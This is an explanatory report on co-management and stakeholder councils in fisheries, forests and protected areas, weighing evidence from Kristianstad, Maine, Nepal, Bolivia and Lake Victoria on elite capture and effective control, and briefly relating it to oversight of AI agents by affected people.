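# Can stakeholder councils govern AI agents? Evidence from fisheries, forests and protected areas

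## What co-management is, and what counts as keeping control

In co-management, governments share the running of fisheries, forests and protected areas with the people who use them. They have done this for decades, usually through a stakeholder council, a standing body of users, affected people, officials and sometimes scientists that makes rules or advises on them. These councils have a mixed record, and some people now propose similar bodies to oversee AI systems. Researchers have followed one co-managed wetland in southern Sweden since the early 2000s.

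### The wetland at Kristianstad

The Helgeå River floods the meadows around the city of Kristianstad in autumn and early spring, and in summer farmers cut hay and graze cattle on them. The managed area covers about 1,100 square kilometres, according to *Kristianstad Wetlands, Sweden*, part of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international survey of ecosystems. Its core was designated a wetland of international importance in 1974 but continued to deteriorate. In the 1980s, according to *Social networks for ecosystem management* by Olsson, Schultz and colleagues, people from several local organisations noticed that bird numbers were falling, the lakes were overgrown and overloaded with nutrients, and farmers were using the meadows less. In 1989 a small group of residents persuaded the municipality's executive board to create an office for the wetland and appoint a director, Sven-Erik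 Magnusson.

The office (then Ecomuseum Kristianstads Vattenrike, now the Biosphere Office) belongs to the municipality but cannot make or enforce rules. It looks for projects that landowners, birdwatchers and authorities each have some reason to join. Hahn, Olsson and colleagues (2006), in *Trust-building, Knowledge Generation and Organizational Innovations*, counted around 20 such projects involving some 200 people, at a cost to the municipality of 1.8 million kronor (about €200,000) a year. Their account rests mainly on long interviews with three staff and three landowners whom the staff and other farmers picked, so it probably overrepresents people who were content with the arrangement.

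One of the office's best-known cases concerned cranes. The birds had always come to the area, but from 1997 their numbers grew, and they fed on farmers' crops. Swedish law forbids hunting them, so farmers drove around their fields trying to chase the cranes onto other people's land, while more and more birdwatchers arrived. In December 1997 the office brought together three farmers (one of whom chaired the local farmers' federation), three birdwatchers and two of its own staff. The next year the group tried spreading grain to lure the cranes off the crops, but the cranes ignored it. A farmer then began to follow the birds and put out grain where they had just landed, after checking with whoever worked the field. The feeding continues, now at a fixed site, where a bird club counts the cranes so that the organisers can adjust the amount of grain, according to Wettemark, Sykes and colleagues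 (2025), in *Kristianstads Vattenrike Biosphere Reserve. Periodic Review 2015–2025*.

Co-management is the sharing of decisions about a resource between a government and the people who use it or are affected by its use. Here, farmers and municipal staff decided on the feeding together. In adaptive management, managers treat each rule as a test, measure its results and revise it. The grain that the cranes ignored was one such test. Adaptive co-management is co-management in which the partners also measure results and revise their rules together.

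The same landscape is also an example of polycentric governance, in which several partly independent decision centres have overlapping remits. The municipality of Kristianstad plans land use. The County Administrative Board, a regional authority, looks after nature reserves and can compensate farmers for severe crane damage. The European Union pays much of the cost of grazing the meadows, and landowners decide what happens on their own land. Olsson and colleagues, following the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, argue that many linked centres can respond to change in more ways than one central authority can. The centres can also obstruct each other. Under an earlier EU scheme, farmers had to repay a year's grant if unusually high water kept them from carrying out their management plan, even though the land was flood meadow. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment listed dependence on EU farm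 subsidies and on a few key individuals among the area's main weaknesses.

### How much power a government shares

The word "co-management" covers very different amounts of power. Researchers who compare fisheries often use a scale with five steps:

- The government decides and informs the users.
- The government consults the users and then decides alone.
- The government and the users decide together, as equal partners.
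- The users work out a decision and the government endorses it.
- The government delegates the decision to the users, who tell it what they have decided.

Kristianstad's standing council, the Consultation Group, ranks low on this scale. It brings together more than 20 associations, authorities and municipal departments, including the farmers' federation, the bird society, two fishery associations, a motor boat club, a beekeepers' club and the Swedish Forestry Agency. It meets three times a year, twice in the field to look at a current problem. The municipality's executive committee appoints the chair and the political members. The office drafts a five-year action plan, which contains non-binding guidelines. The group discusses the plan, and the executive committee adopts it.

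UNESCO, the United Nations body that recognises the area as a biosphere reserve, asks its reserves whether local consultation is "decisional, consultative or merely to inform the population". Wettemark and colleagues, who work for the office, answer that the group is mainly advisory, but elsewhere in the same document they cite it as an example of co-management. Many writers use the term for any regular collaboration, so it is a poor guide to how much power a council has.

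Advisory bodies can still influence decisions. Between 1989 and 2004, the nature reserves in the area grew from 182 hectares to more than 3,500, which Hahn and colleagues credit to the office's collaboration with national and county authorities. The office had maps, contacts and patience, but relied on those authorities for legal power. An advisory body like this depends on finding someone with authority who wants to listen.

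### Ostrom's eight principles

Much of the thinking about shared control goes back to Ostrom, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009. She studied common-pool resources. A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and one person's use leaves less for others. The standard example is a fish stock. Another is the groundwater under the Kristianstad plain, which both households and farms draw on. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared user-run systems that had lasted for generations, such as Swiss mountain pastures and Spanish irrigation canals, with others that had failed, and identified eight features of the lasting ones.

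1. Clear boundaries: people know who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Rules that suit the place: limits on use fit local conditions, and the benefits people get are in proportion to the work they put in.
3. A say in the rules: most people who live under a rule can take part in changing it.
4. Monitoring: those who check on the resource and its users answer to the users, or are users themselves.
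5. Graduated sanctions: a first offence brings a light penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring heavier ones.
6. Cheap ways to settle disputes: users and officials can get to a local forum quickly and at little cost.
7. Freedom to organise: outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested layers: where the resource belongs to a larger system, local bodies work inside wider ones that handle what crosses their borders.

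Ostrom's communities mostly governed themselves. A council that a government creates and can close starts from a weaker position, so her list may not all apply to it. Kristianstad does well on monitoring, settling disputes and nested layers, but it has no sanctions. Its freedom to organise is also fragile, because the municipality has considered several proposals to put the office under an ordinary department. Magnusson told Hahn and colleagues, "We exist only as long as people within the municipality like our work."

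### Three tests of control

A council has effective control when even people who would rather ignore its decisions have to follow them, and what it governs changes as a result. Neither strict rules nor a recovering fish stock is enough to show control, since the rules may do nothing for the fish, and the stock may have recovered because the water temperature changed while the council did very little.

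Control can fail through capture, when a council's decisions come to serve its strongest members instead of its stated purpose. In elite capture, those who benefit are the richer or better connected members of a local community. Membership alone does not show whether a council has been captured, because one full of large landowners might still serve its purpose, while a balanced council might fail to. In a 2024 master's thesis that Wettemark and colleagues summarise, people interviewed at Kristianstad thought that the Consultation Group represented the community well, although some interests might dominate. This possibility is a reason to examine the group's decisions, but it is far from enough to show capture.

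Drift is a less visible failure, and it can happen without capture. A council's rules stay the same, or nobody applies them, while the thing they govern changes. Flood planning in Kristianstad is a close example, though it is the municipality's job and not the council's. Johannessen and Hahn (2012), in *Social learning towards a more adaptive paradigm*, found that the municipality learned something about floods but kept building on low-lying land, feeling safe behind its embankments.

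Three questions can test whether any council has effective control: Are its decisions binding? Does the resource respond to them? Does the council keep control when the strongest party objects?

Kristianstad mostly fails the first test, partly by choice. Outside the protected zones most of the land is private, and the office needs the owner's consent to do anything there. Reserves and land-use plans are binding, but other bodies adopt them. One landowner interviewed by Hahn and colleagues had great confidence in the office's staff but disliked nature reserves because they would hand management rights to the county, where an arrogant official might one day take over. Hans Cronert, who ran the office's conservation work, worried instead that a voluntary promise would lapse when the owner died or sold the land. Farmers talk to the office in good part because it lacks legal force, but for the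 same reason their agreements with it may not last.

The ecological results have been mixed. Between 2015 and 2025 the office built or restored 185 hectares of wetland, and the share of the municipality's lakes, rivers and other water bodies in good condition rose from 20 to about 35 per cent, Wettemark and colleagues report. But over the past 20 years, breeding geese on Lake Hammarsjön fell from around 800 pairs to 70. Wading birds have kept declining despite work by the office and the county to help them, and the black-tailed godwit, a long-legged wader that nests in wet meadows, has probably raised no young in the area in recent years. The office compiled these figures itself for a UNESCO assessment, and Kristianstads Vattenrike Biosphere Reserve (2026) expected the decision during 2026. Because the office was reviewing its own work, it had reason to emphasize successes, which makes the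 declines it reports in bird numbers more believable.

The causes of these changes are much harder to establish. Wading birds are declining in most of Sweden, so their decline at Kristianstad does not show that the collaboration failed. The otter has come back to the river, but it has recovered across Sweden from the environmental toxins that drove it out, so the council can claim little credit for its return. Before-and-after figures from one place cannot separate a council's effect from everything else that happened there, so isolating that effect requires a comparison with similar places that had no council.

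Kristianstad provides the least evidence on the third test, because its method is designed to avoid the confrontation. "We don't invite negative persons in the beginning of the process," Magnusson said. He hoped the doubters would come round once they saw that their neighbours were satisfied. The municipality had also decided in advance that the aim was to enhance the value of the ecosystem, and people who accepted that aim were welcome to join. Hahn and colleagues think this clear direction probably explains the success. They add that collaboration on more controversial issues would need a kind of political leadership that they rarely saw.

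Serious objections are likely to arise over land for building, and the results there are mixed. In 2005 the municipality moved sandy grasslands near the coastal town of Åhus from its development land into its conservation fund. More recently, developers' plans prevailed in the same town, and about 14 hectares of pine forest were cut down to make room for businesses. The Consultation Group had no power to decide either case. A council that has only ever worked by agreement may be respected enough to win a dispute, or it may have avoided the disputes it would lose, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

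### Councils for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools or accounts, with little supervision. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and can change it or switch it off. A retailer whose agent reads complaints and issues refunds is a deployer, and so is a landlord whose agent sorts repair requests and books the plumber. The customers and tenants did not choose the agent and seldom see its instructions.

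People propose stakeholder bodies for such agents for reasons similar to those in Kristianstad. The deployer gets the savings, while other people are harmed by many of the agent's mistakes. Those people also know things that the deployer's figures can miss. For example, a tenant knows that the plumber never came, even if the agent has closed the request. And an agent can change whenever its deployer gives it a new model or tool, so rules written at launch may soon be out of date. A council of affected people could, in principle, notice the problem and revise the rule. The third test is easy to picture, since the deployer owns the agent, pays for it and controls the off switch.

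There are three broad positions on whether stakeholder councils can govern. The first is that they can, because users and officials who share real authority can keep control of what they oversee. Supporters cite many co-managed fisheries as evidence. The second is that councils get captured, so whoever was strongest before the council existed ends up running it. The third is that councils can govern only within limits that another body sets.

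## The case that stakeholder councils can keep control

People who think councils can govern usually start from what users know. Someone who has fished one bay for thirty years notices when the catch shrinks or the mix of species changes, often before officials have survey data. Ostrom makes three more arguments in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*. Users know who among them keeps their word, so they can spend less on guards. They are more likely to obey rules they regard as legitimate, and more likely to regard rules as legitimate if they helped write them. And because they bear the cost of monitoring, they have a reason to choose rules that are easy to check. A closed season, for example, is easier to check than a catch limit, because the whole harbour can see a boat go out but hardly anyone can tell that it has landed fifty kilos too many.

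Some users also record what they notice. Around 2005 Peter Halmay, who had dived for sea urchins off San Diego for decades, began recording his harvest, the urchins' biology, the animals living around them and the state of the seabed. He worked through the results with scientists. A few years later, according to a 2011 University of Washington press release, more than 60 per cent of San Diego's urchin fishers were collecting such data, in more detail than any agency was likely to pay for.

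Fikret Berkes, a Canadian ecologist who has written about co-management for decades, emphasizes learning more. Officials may understand a whole fish stock while users understand a single bay, so neither side knows enough at first. In a good partnership they learn from each other, often through a go-between like the office at Kristianstad.

Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, argues that the tools that suit industrial fleets under strong governments are quite different from those that suit small fisheries or weaker states. His colleague Nicolás Gutiérrez said that most of the world's fisheries "are not – and never will be – managed by strong centralized governments". So a council doesn't have to outperform a well-funded ministry if the realistic alternative is a law that nobody enforces.

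Most of these arguments are about people who use the resource every day. They apply less well to other council members, such as a conservation group whose staff know the fishery mainly from reports.

### Several decision centres instead of one

Ostrom also argued that several authorities are safer than one, because nobody can be sure in advance that a rule will work. In her example, every change of rules along a coast has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If a single agency regulates the coast, one change in ten fails everywhere at once. If three independent authorities each regulate a stretch, each still fails one time in ten, but the chance that all three fail together is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. (Her article gives one in a hundred, which is the figure for two authorities.)

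The chance that at least one of the three stretches fails is higher, at about 27 per cent. But if one does fail, the neighbouring stretches probably still have rules that work, which the people managing it can copy.

The calculation assumes that the authorities fail independently, but often they won't. If half of each authority's risk comes from something they share, such as a faulty stock survey, the chance that all three fail together is about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times what Ostrom's assumption would give. Ostrom limited the argument to resources that are fairly separable, so it fits lobsters near the shore much better than tuna that cross an ocean.

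She didn't recommend leaving everything to local groups, either. Some users never organise, and some choose rules that ruin the resource. A local boss or small elite may run things for their own benefit, and a group that has had one bad experience with a new rule may stop trying new ones. She proposed keeping local bodies within larger ones, with courts to protect people's rights and scientists who can pass findings from one place to another.

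Her main example was the lobster fishery in Maine. To fish there, a person had to join a "harbor gang", the group that worked out of one harbour, and could set traps only in that gang's waters. The gangs punished intruders by secretly destroying their gear. State law set minimum and maximum sizes for lobsters and protected breeding females. In the late 1920s, when stocks were very low and many harbours were ignoring the rules, the state took measures that included threatening to close the fishery. By the late 1930s most people were complying and the stock had rebounded.

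In the 1990s the gang system was weakening, so the state divided the coast into zones with elected councils, which could decide on trap limits and fishing days and times. Ostrom reported that about six patrol officers on the water were enough to police 6,800 lobstermen and all the other fisheries, and to enforce the coastal environmental laws. She also cited statistical evidence that the gangs' territories helped conserve lobsters.

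Maine is good evidence on the first test of control, because the rules were binding on people who would have preferred to ignore them. The recovery of the 1930s is weaker evidence on the second, because stocks can rebound for other reasons. The local groups also could not restore order without a state that could credibly threaten to shut everyone down.

Washington State's salmon fisheries provide rare evidence on the third test. In the mid-1970s a court ruled that Indian tribes with treaties more than a century old had a right to half the fish that passed through their usual fishing areas. The state then had to manage salmon jointly with 21 tribes. Ostrom thought the new system worked much better than the old one, in which state and federal agencies had lumped species together and paid little attention to the rivers where salmon breed. The tribes concentrated on particular stocks. State involvement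 also made it safer for each group to limit its fishing, because each knew the others faced similar restrictions. The tribes had a legal right to their share, so they did not depend on officials liking their work, as Magnusson's office at Kristianstad did.

### The study of 130 fisheries

Maine and Washington are famous partly because they went well, so they can't show how often shared control succeeds. Gutiérrez, Hilborn and the Uruguayan scientist Omar Defeo sought a broader picture in a 2011 *Nature* study of 130 co-managed fisheries in 44 countries. They drew on scientific papers, official and unofficial reports, and interviews. For each fishery, they recorded which of 19 attributes it had, such as a respected local leader, catch quotas or a protected area. They then answered eight yes-or-no questions about its outcomes, such as whether the community had gained power and whether fish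 had become more abundant, and counted the yeses to get its score.

The University of Washington gives the spread of scores:

| Score out of 8 | Share of fisheries |
|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 40% |
| 4 or 5 | 25% |
| 2 or 3 | 18% |
| 0 or 1 | 17% |

Roughly two-thirds of the fisheries had at least four good outcomes, while one in six had almost none. The score counts a gain in community power the same as a gain in fish, so a fishery could get a middling score even if its stock had not improved.

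Success depended heavily on how many attributes a fishery had. Scores were close to zero for fisheries with fewer than eight, and above eight they rose with each additional attribute. The three scientists put this down to redundancy in the rules. If fishers cheat on their quotas, for instance, a closed area may still protect some of the fish. This redundancy differs from Ostrom's because it comes from several rules in one place instead of several authorities along a coast.

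Strong leadership was the most important attribute for success, followed by quotas, social cohesion and protected areas. Enforcement mattered less, which is surprising because Ostrom's principles include both monitoring and sanctions. Perhaps neighbours in a close community enforce the rules informally, but the study can't show whether they do.

The study probably overstates the effect of leaders. Researchers who write about a thriving fishery are likely to mention its leader, whereas an equally respected skipper in a fishery that collapsed may never appear in a report. Success can also create leaders, because fishers have little reason to replace the head of a cooperative that is making them money. Even if the effect is real, it is hard to design a council around it. A government can't create a trusted leader by law, as it can a quota, and a council that relies on such a leader may fall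 apart when that person leaves. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment reported the same weakness at Kristianstad.

The study also had no comparison group of fisheries under top-down management. Christopher Costello, an economist who was not involved in the study, wrote that co-managed fisheries could work "possibly even better than top-down approaches", and the data support no stronger claim. Because the data are observational, an attribute associated with success may not have caused it.

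Finally, the sample included only fisheries whose local institutions had the power to make decisions, so Kristianstad's Consultation Group would not have qualified. The study is a fair test of whether users with real authority can govern, but it leaves out every council that failed because the government never gave it that authority. The 65 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how a newly announced council will do.

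In one of the best-known successes, it is hard to tell how much the council contributed. Until the late 1980s anyone could collect loco, a valuable sea snail, along the coast of Chile, and overfishing was severe. In 1988 fishers, scientists and the government agreed that only local fishers could take loco from one four-kilometre stretch. The fishers came to treat the stock like a savings account, and two decades later there were more than 700 such areas with over 20,000 fishers. The agreement gave the fishers both a say in the rules and the exclusive right to the snails, and that right might have helped a good deal even if a ministry had made all the rules.

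### Small-scale fisheries, case by case

Seven years later, d'Armengol, Prieto Castillo and colleagues, in *A systematic review of co-managed small-scale fisheries* (2018), took a different approach. They screened 626 articles and book chapters and kept 67, which described 91 fisheries in 37 countries. They then counted what the original researchers had reported. By their count 76 per cent of the cases had positive results, 17 per cent had mixed ones and 7 per cent failed. The separate outcomes are more informative than these totals:

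| Outcome | Cases reporting it | Better | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' participation | 71 | 67 | 3 | 1 |
| Compliance with rules | 48 | 34 | 10 | 4 |
| Abundance of species | 29 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Catches | 24 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Income | 17 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Conflict | 42 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Inequality of power | 14 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Fair sharing of benefits | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Participation improved nearly everywhere, but this is almost true by definition, because co-management means letting users take part. The compliance figures are better evidence, and they support Ostrom's claim that people obey rules they helped to make. In an Indonesian example from the review, fishers who had helped to design a coastal plan complied more and banned some very destructive fishing methods. The results for fish are also encouraging, although only 29 of the 91 cases reported on abundance.

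The case for councils is weaker on conflict, which stayed the same or got worse in two-thirds of the cases that reported on it. In Vietnam's Tam Giang Lagoon, new fishery associations mediated disputes over who could fish where. On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, bringing indigenous people's traditional hunting into the management plan led to more conflict with tour operators and local residents. D'Armengol and colleagues point out that more conflict can be a good sign if it means that people whom the authorities used to ignore are now being heard. That may well be right, but it makes conflict hard to score as an outcome.

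Researchers relied on users' perceptions for a baseline in nearly half of the cases (44) and had a control group in only 23. People who have spent years on a council may believe the fish are recovering when they aren't, so fish counts on reefs with and without local control are more convincing. Many of the fisheries had also been open to everyone before co-management began, so closing them to outsiders could account for some of the improvement, as it could in Chile.

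The review's most quoted finding is that partnerships do better when they include a range of interests. The odds that their overall outcomes improved rather than stayed the same were 8.67 times as high as for partnerships without that range. For participation, compliance and other features of the management process, the figure was 13.5. (These numbers follow the article's table; its text swaps them.) If it holds, this finding would strongly support stakeholder councils, which exist to bring different interests together.

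This finding needs a lot of caution, though. The margins of error are about as large as the estimates, and the team tested many variables against many outcomes, so some links should turn up by chance. Using the same method, the team also found that ecological outcomes were about 30 times as likely to improve as to stay the same where researchers had reported illegal fishing. None of the models with more than one explanatory variable gave a significant result, so the review can't separate the effect of diversity from the effects of whatever tends to come with it.

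The cases also contain little evidence about powerful opponents. Only six of the 91 fisheries reported any industrial fishing, and where it was present, the size, diversity and abundance of species were less likely to improve. Governments had usually shared a good deal of power. In 17 of the 48 cases that described how power was shared, users and officials were equals, at least in theory. In another 16, the users decided and the government endorsed the result. Nine partnerships had ended, three of them because the government withdrew its commitment or support. Another broke down after three years because it could not cope with natural swings in the fishery, and the stock ran out.

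### Forests in Bolivia, Peru and Nepal

Forest researchers have an advantage over fisheries researchers because satellites record tree cover whether or not a place has a council. This lets them compare places that shared control with similar places that did not.

In 1996 Bolivia gave its municipalities substantial rights, duties and resources to manage some of their forests, while Peru kept most of these powers in the central government. *Decentralization can help reduce deforestation when user groups engage with local government* (Wright, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) studied 100 municipal territories in each country, matching Bolivian territories with similar Peruvian ones. On average, decentralisation was associated with 2.6 per cent less forest loss per year.

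Decentralisation was associated with clearly lower deforestation where groups of forest users often met local officials to give their views on forestry, but it had no significant effect where such meetings were rare. The government had handed over power everywhere, yet meetings were frequent in only 26 of the 100 Bolivian municipalities studied.

Those 26 municipalities also had more of the features that Ostrom associated with lasting commons. They were more likely to intervene in forest disputes, run monitoring programmes, employ staff trained in forestry or farming, and have cooperation agreements with their neighbours. Wright and colleagues think engagement led to these features. But a capable mayor could be the reason a municipality both hires foresters and holds meetings, in which case the meetings matter less than they seem to.

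In Peru, engagement was associated with more deforestation. Peruvian municipalities had no mandate for forestry, but they had a mandate and some funding for agriculture. The researchers suggest that users who were heard may have received help with farming, which often competes with forest for land. If they are right, giving people a say leads a body to do more of what it already has the power to do. A council attached to an office responsible only for growth might therefore speed growth up.

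Bolivia and Peru may differ in other ways that explain the result. Wright and colleagues reply that they controlled for earlier deforestation in each territory, and that Peru had the lower national rate, so Bolivia's advantage was not simply a national one. All Bolivian municipalities also received their powers at the same time, so the government could not have chosen places where forests were already doing well. Still, *Decentralization and deforestation* (Wright 2012), an earlier paper on the two countries, found that decentralisation had an ambiguous effect, while polycentric governance helped forests more in decentralised settings. The finding that decentralisation needs something else to work is probably more reliable than the 2.6 per cent figure. The bodies studied were elected local governments that users lobbied, so they are only partly comparable to stakeholder councils.

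In Nepal, groups of local users make the day-to-day decisions for about a quarter of the country's forest. Johan Oldekop and colleagues (2019) combined data on more than 18,000 community forests with satellite images and census records for 1.36 million households, and controlled for other factors that could affect deforestation and poverty. The University of Manchester's summary, *Community forest management simultaneously reduces poverty and deforestation in Nepal*, reports that community management led to a 37 per cent relative reduction in deforestation and a 4.3 per cent relative reduction in poverty between 2000 and 2012. Areas with community management were also 51 per cent more likely to have reductions in both.

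In absolute terms the effects were modest. The 37 per cent reduction in deforestation amounts to 1.7 hectares of forest saved in each small administrative area, which implies that a typical area would otherwise have lost only about 4.6 hectares. Poverty fell by 14 households per area. Benefits were greater where community forests were larger and older, as one would expect if the groups were causing them. But community forests in poorer areas did less to reduce deforestation, and the briefing warns that they may need extra support.

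Nepal's record looks less impressive in a different comparison. Economic Development & Institutions' *Community Forestry Management Mechanisms behind a success story in Nepal* (2021) cites a 2018 study by Bluffstone and colleagues, which found that forests under official user groups stored no more carbon than matched forests that villagers managed informally. This doesn't contradict the study of forest area, because carbon is a different measure and the informal forests also had local people in charge. But together the two studies suggest that users may matter more than their group's official status, and that registering villagers who already look after a forest may add little.

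Evidence from other countries weakly supports the same conclusion. *Designing effective land management programmes for both people and the environment* (2025), a review by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), covered 60 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Programmes that moved land management to local bodies raised incomes, increased investment in forests and strengthened the governance of natural resources. The review did not find significant effects on longer-term environmental outcomes, and most of its pooled results rest on fewer than ten programmes. A separate 3ie summary covers five evaluations of forest decentralisation, from countries including India and Kenya. All five found gains in tree cover for "at least some types of areas", a fairly easy standard to meet.

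How far Nepal's results apply elsewhere is uncertain. *The data not collected on community forestry* (Hajjar, Oldekop and colleagues, 2016) examined 697 cases in the research literature and found that more than half came from India and Nepal, although communities control roughly eight times as much forest in Latin America as in South Asia. Fewer than 30 per cent of the cases included information on whether local leaders were accountable to their communities, which matters for assessing the risk of elite capture.

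### Protected areas

A national park is a harder case for shared control, because its purpose is often to stop local people from doing things they want to do. A fishing community that limits its catch can expect more fish, but villagers beside a park may get no such benefit while having to walk farther for firewood and cope with elephants in their maize.

A 2016 global assessment by Oldekop and others, cited by d'Armengol and colleagues, found that co-management can bring local communities greater benefits from protected areas, on land and at sea, by strengthening their rights and their part in decisions. When it goes badly, local people can end up worse off. In Uganda, participants in one collaborative management programme told evaluators that they lacked access to enough food, 3ie reports. The agreement prevented them from hunting and collecting fruit, and wild animals destroyed their crops.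 Although they had a formal partnership with the authorities, they evidently had too little influence over its terms.

Little is known about whether shared governance protects nature better. Macura, Secco and Pullin (2015), in *What evidence exists on the impact of governance type on the conservation*, searched for studies of forest protected areas run by governments, private owners, communities or some combination of these. They had planned a full review of the effects, but the literature was so scattered that they mapped the available studies instead. They found 57 relevant studies, mostly from Latin America and South Asia. Many lacked a baseline or a suitable comparison, and none measured whether protecting one forest had shifted damage to nearby forests.

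A decade later the evidence gap remained. Protected areas had the least evidence of the three kinds of programme in 3ie's 2025 review, even though they cover 18 per cent of the world's land and inland waters. The few usable evaluations found slightly less deforestation and small gains in income. But 3ie treated protected areas and local management as separate kinds of programme, so its results can't show whether a park does better with a council than without one. To find out, researchers would need to track wildlife and neighbours' incomes in and around similar parks, starting before some of them set up councils and continuing for years afterwards.

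## The case that councils are captured by their strongest members

The second position is that whoever was strongest before a council existed ends up running it. This can happen without cheating, because some people can spare the time for meetings more easily than others.

A hypothetical landing site has four boat owners and 200 hired crew. A proposed rule would shift $2,000 a year from the crew to the owners, so each owner would gain $500 and each crew member would lose $10. The council meets four times a year. If a crew member earns $5 a day, attending every meeting would cost him $20 in lost pay to protect $10, and his one voice might not change the result. An owner whose day is worth ten times as much would give up $200 for a good chance of gaining $500. The owners therefore attend and most of the crew don't, even though the two groups have the same total at stake.

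Regular attendance gives the owners other advantages. The council needs figures on catches and the cost of nets, which the owners have. When a seat falls vacant, the council needs someone who can read the papers, get to town and work without pay, and the owners know such a person, perhaps a brother or an employee. Before long the rules start to favour the owners, even if no one proposes anything openly unfair. A flat licence fee that an owner with five boats hardly notices may shut out a man with one canoe, and so may a minimum boat length justified as conservation. Each such rule makes the owners a little richer and helps them win the next decision.

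Most councils are set up among people who are already unequal. For *Wealth and the distribution of benefits from tropical forests*, Andersson, Smith and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,929 households in 130 villages in six countries and found that richer households took a disproportionately large share of what the forest yielded. They can buy chainsaws and trucks, hire workers and use their influence to get access to the best parts of the forest. But more than 80 per cent of the forest income came from state-owned forests, so the figures describe the inequality a new council would inherit and can't show that councils cause it. Income from outside the village, such as government support and payments for conservation, often favoured poorer households.

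### Ribot on participation without representation

Council seats usually go to organised groups, which makes councils easier to capture. In *Democratic Decentralization of Natural Resources*, a report for the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, Ribot (2002) wrote that "pluralism without representation favors the most organized and powerful groups."

Ribot cared about whom decision-makers answer to. A farmers' federation answers to its members, and a conservation charity answers largely to its donors. An elected village government answers, at least in principle, to everyone in the village, including day labourers who belong to no association. Ribot therefore wanted governments to give powers to elected local bodies first. Interest groups, charities and traditional chiefs could take part, but a representative body should oversee them. He considered handing public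 powers to a company or a charity to be privatisation, even if the government called it decentralisation.

Ribot thought it was dangerous to give power to local bodies that don't represent and answer to the population, and that representatives could do little without power. Most of the reforms he reviewed provided only accountable representation or only power. He also wanted the law to make local powers secure, because if a minister can take them back at will, local leaders have to please the minister before their own voters. Ribot drew on field studies in five African countries and on cases from Asia and Latin America, and he described the findings as preliminary.

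By this standard, Kristianstad's Consultation Group is a clear case of pluralism, since most of its members speak for associations and authorities. But the group is subordinate to an elected municipality, which adopts the plan, so Ribot might have worried about it less than about an independent council with real power.

### Why capture may grow with time

Persha and Andersson (2014) tested this idea statistically in *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes*. Their data covered 56 forests and 174 community groups in four countries, before and after governments decentralised control of the forests. They compared how evenly people within each community shared the forest harvest.

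Decentralisation led to more local rule-making, as its supporters had hoped. It also came with a significantly higher risk that local elites would capture the harvest, and this risk grew over time. The risk was much lower where an external organisation had helped to organise the local forest institution.

The time effect matters for a standing council because it has no end date. If capture builds up slowly, the council will look its best in its first few years, when funders usually evaluate it. A successful three-year pilot would then be weak evidence of how well the council will work in year ten.

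Capture could grow over time for several reasons. Long-serving members may learn the procedures and choose their successors. Outside supporters may run out of money and leave. And if the council does its job, the resource becomes more valuable, so control of it is worth more. All three explanations are plausible, but Persha and Andersson's finding doesn't distinguish between them. The places that decentralised first may also have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to the age of their institutions.

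In Nepal, by contrast, older community forests brought greater reductions in deforestation and poverty. Both findings can be true, because a forest group can get better at protecting trees while its leaders take a growing share of the timber. Average poverty may even fall while this happens. Anyone who judges a council only by the state of the resource could therefore miss capture. Ribot reasonably advised governments to give decentralisation time before judging it, but they should also keep checking who benefits.

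The effect of outside help is encouraging but hard to interpret. An outside organisation can insist on seats for poorer users, train them and give them someone to complain to. But it may also have chosen villages where the leaders were already fairly honest. The finding concerns help in organising the institution, so it doesn't show that outsiders who arrive fifteen years later can weaken an elite's control.

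*Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, a doctoral dissertation, combines case studies of three local governments with seven years of records from 38 local governments, showing who received timber from public forests to build and repair houses. Capture was lower where the state or an outside body targeted benefits to the poor, and where independent people or groups kept challenging the elite. A council's founders can't easily create such independent challengers, but they can at least avoid giving its leaders ways to punish critics.

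### The beach units of Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria, which Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda share, has around 1,500 landing sites and 200,000 fishers. The most valuable catch is Nile perch, which colonial authorities introduced in the 1950s and factories now export. From the late 1990s the three governments set up beach management units, with money from the World Bank and later the European Union. Everyone who worked in fishing at a landing site had to register with its unit, and the members elected a committee of nine to fifteen people. The committee kept a register, joined patrols against illegal fishing and helped settle disputes.

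The designers had tried to prevent capture. Male boat owners had dominated earlier committees, so the new guidelines gave them only 30 per cent of the seats, according to *The political economy of fisheries co-management* (Nunan, 2020). Boat crew got 30 per cent, a mixed group of processors, boat builders and others got 30 per cent, and fish traders got 10 per cent. At least three members had to be women.

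*Promoting Social Accountability for Equitable Fisheries Within Beach Management Units* (Etiegni, Kooy and Irvine, 2019) examines the units at four Kenyan beaches, drawing on 52 interviews from 2013 and 2014, group discussions and the units' records. All four chairpersons were boat owners. Only people who had paid a registration fee could vote, and fishers and traders said that owners who wanted the chair paid other people's fees in election years. Most fishers worked for boat owners, so standing against an owner could mean standing against an employer.

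The chair was a valuable post because the government often told chairpersons first about coming patrols. Interviewees said that leaders passed the news to family and friends. Before an inspection on one beach, the researchers themselves saw most of the beach seines (long nets that fishers drag to the shore, illegal because they catch young fish) disappear. The nets were back as soon as the inspection ended. A fisherman there said his chairperson owned four of them.

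Members could do little about it. The regulations required at least four assemblies a year, but only the chairperson could call one, and just two of the four beaches had held even one in a year. Over 90 per cent of the fisherfolk interviewed said they had no part in decisions about the unit's money. One treasurer told the researchers that anyone could see the books, but then declined to produce them. A leader on another beach defended sharing out the fines by saying that the work was unpaid and "basically charity work". He had a point, because an unpaid post suits people who are already well off or can make money from it in other ways.

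These leaders did not need to change the fishing rules, which the government wrote. They could simply choose when to enforce them, and against whom. This matters for anyone designing a council, because a body that seems too weak to be worth capturing may still control inspections, fines or information. Elections and reserved seats didn't prevent the problem either. (Ribot had recommended several kinds of accountability at once for public bodies.)

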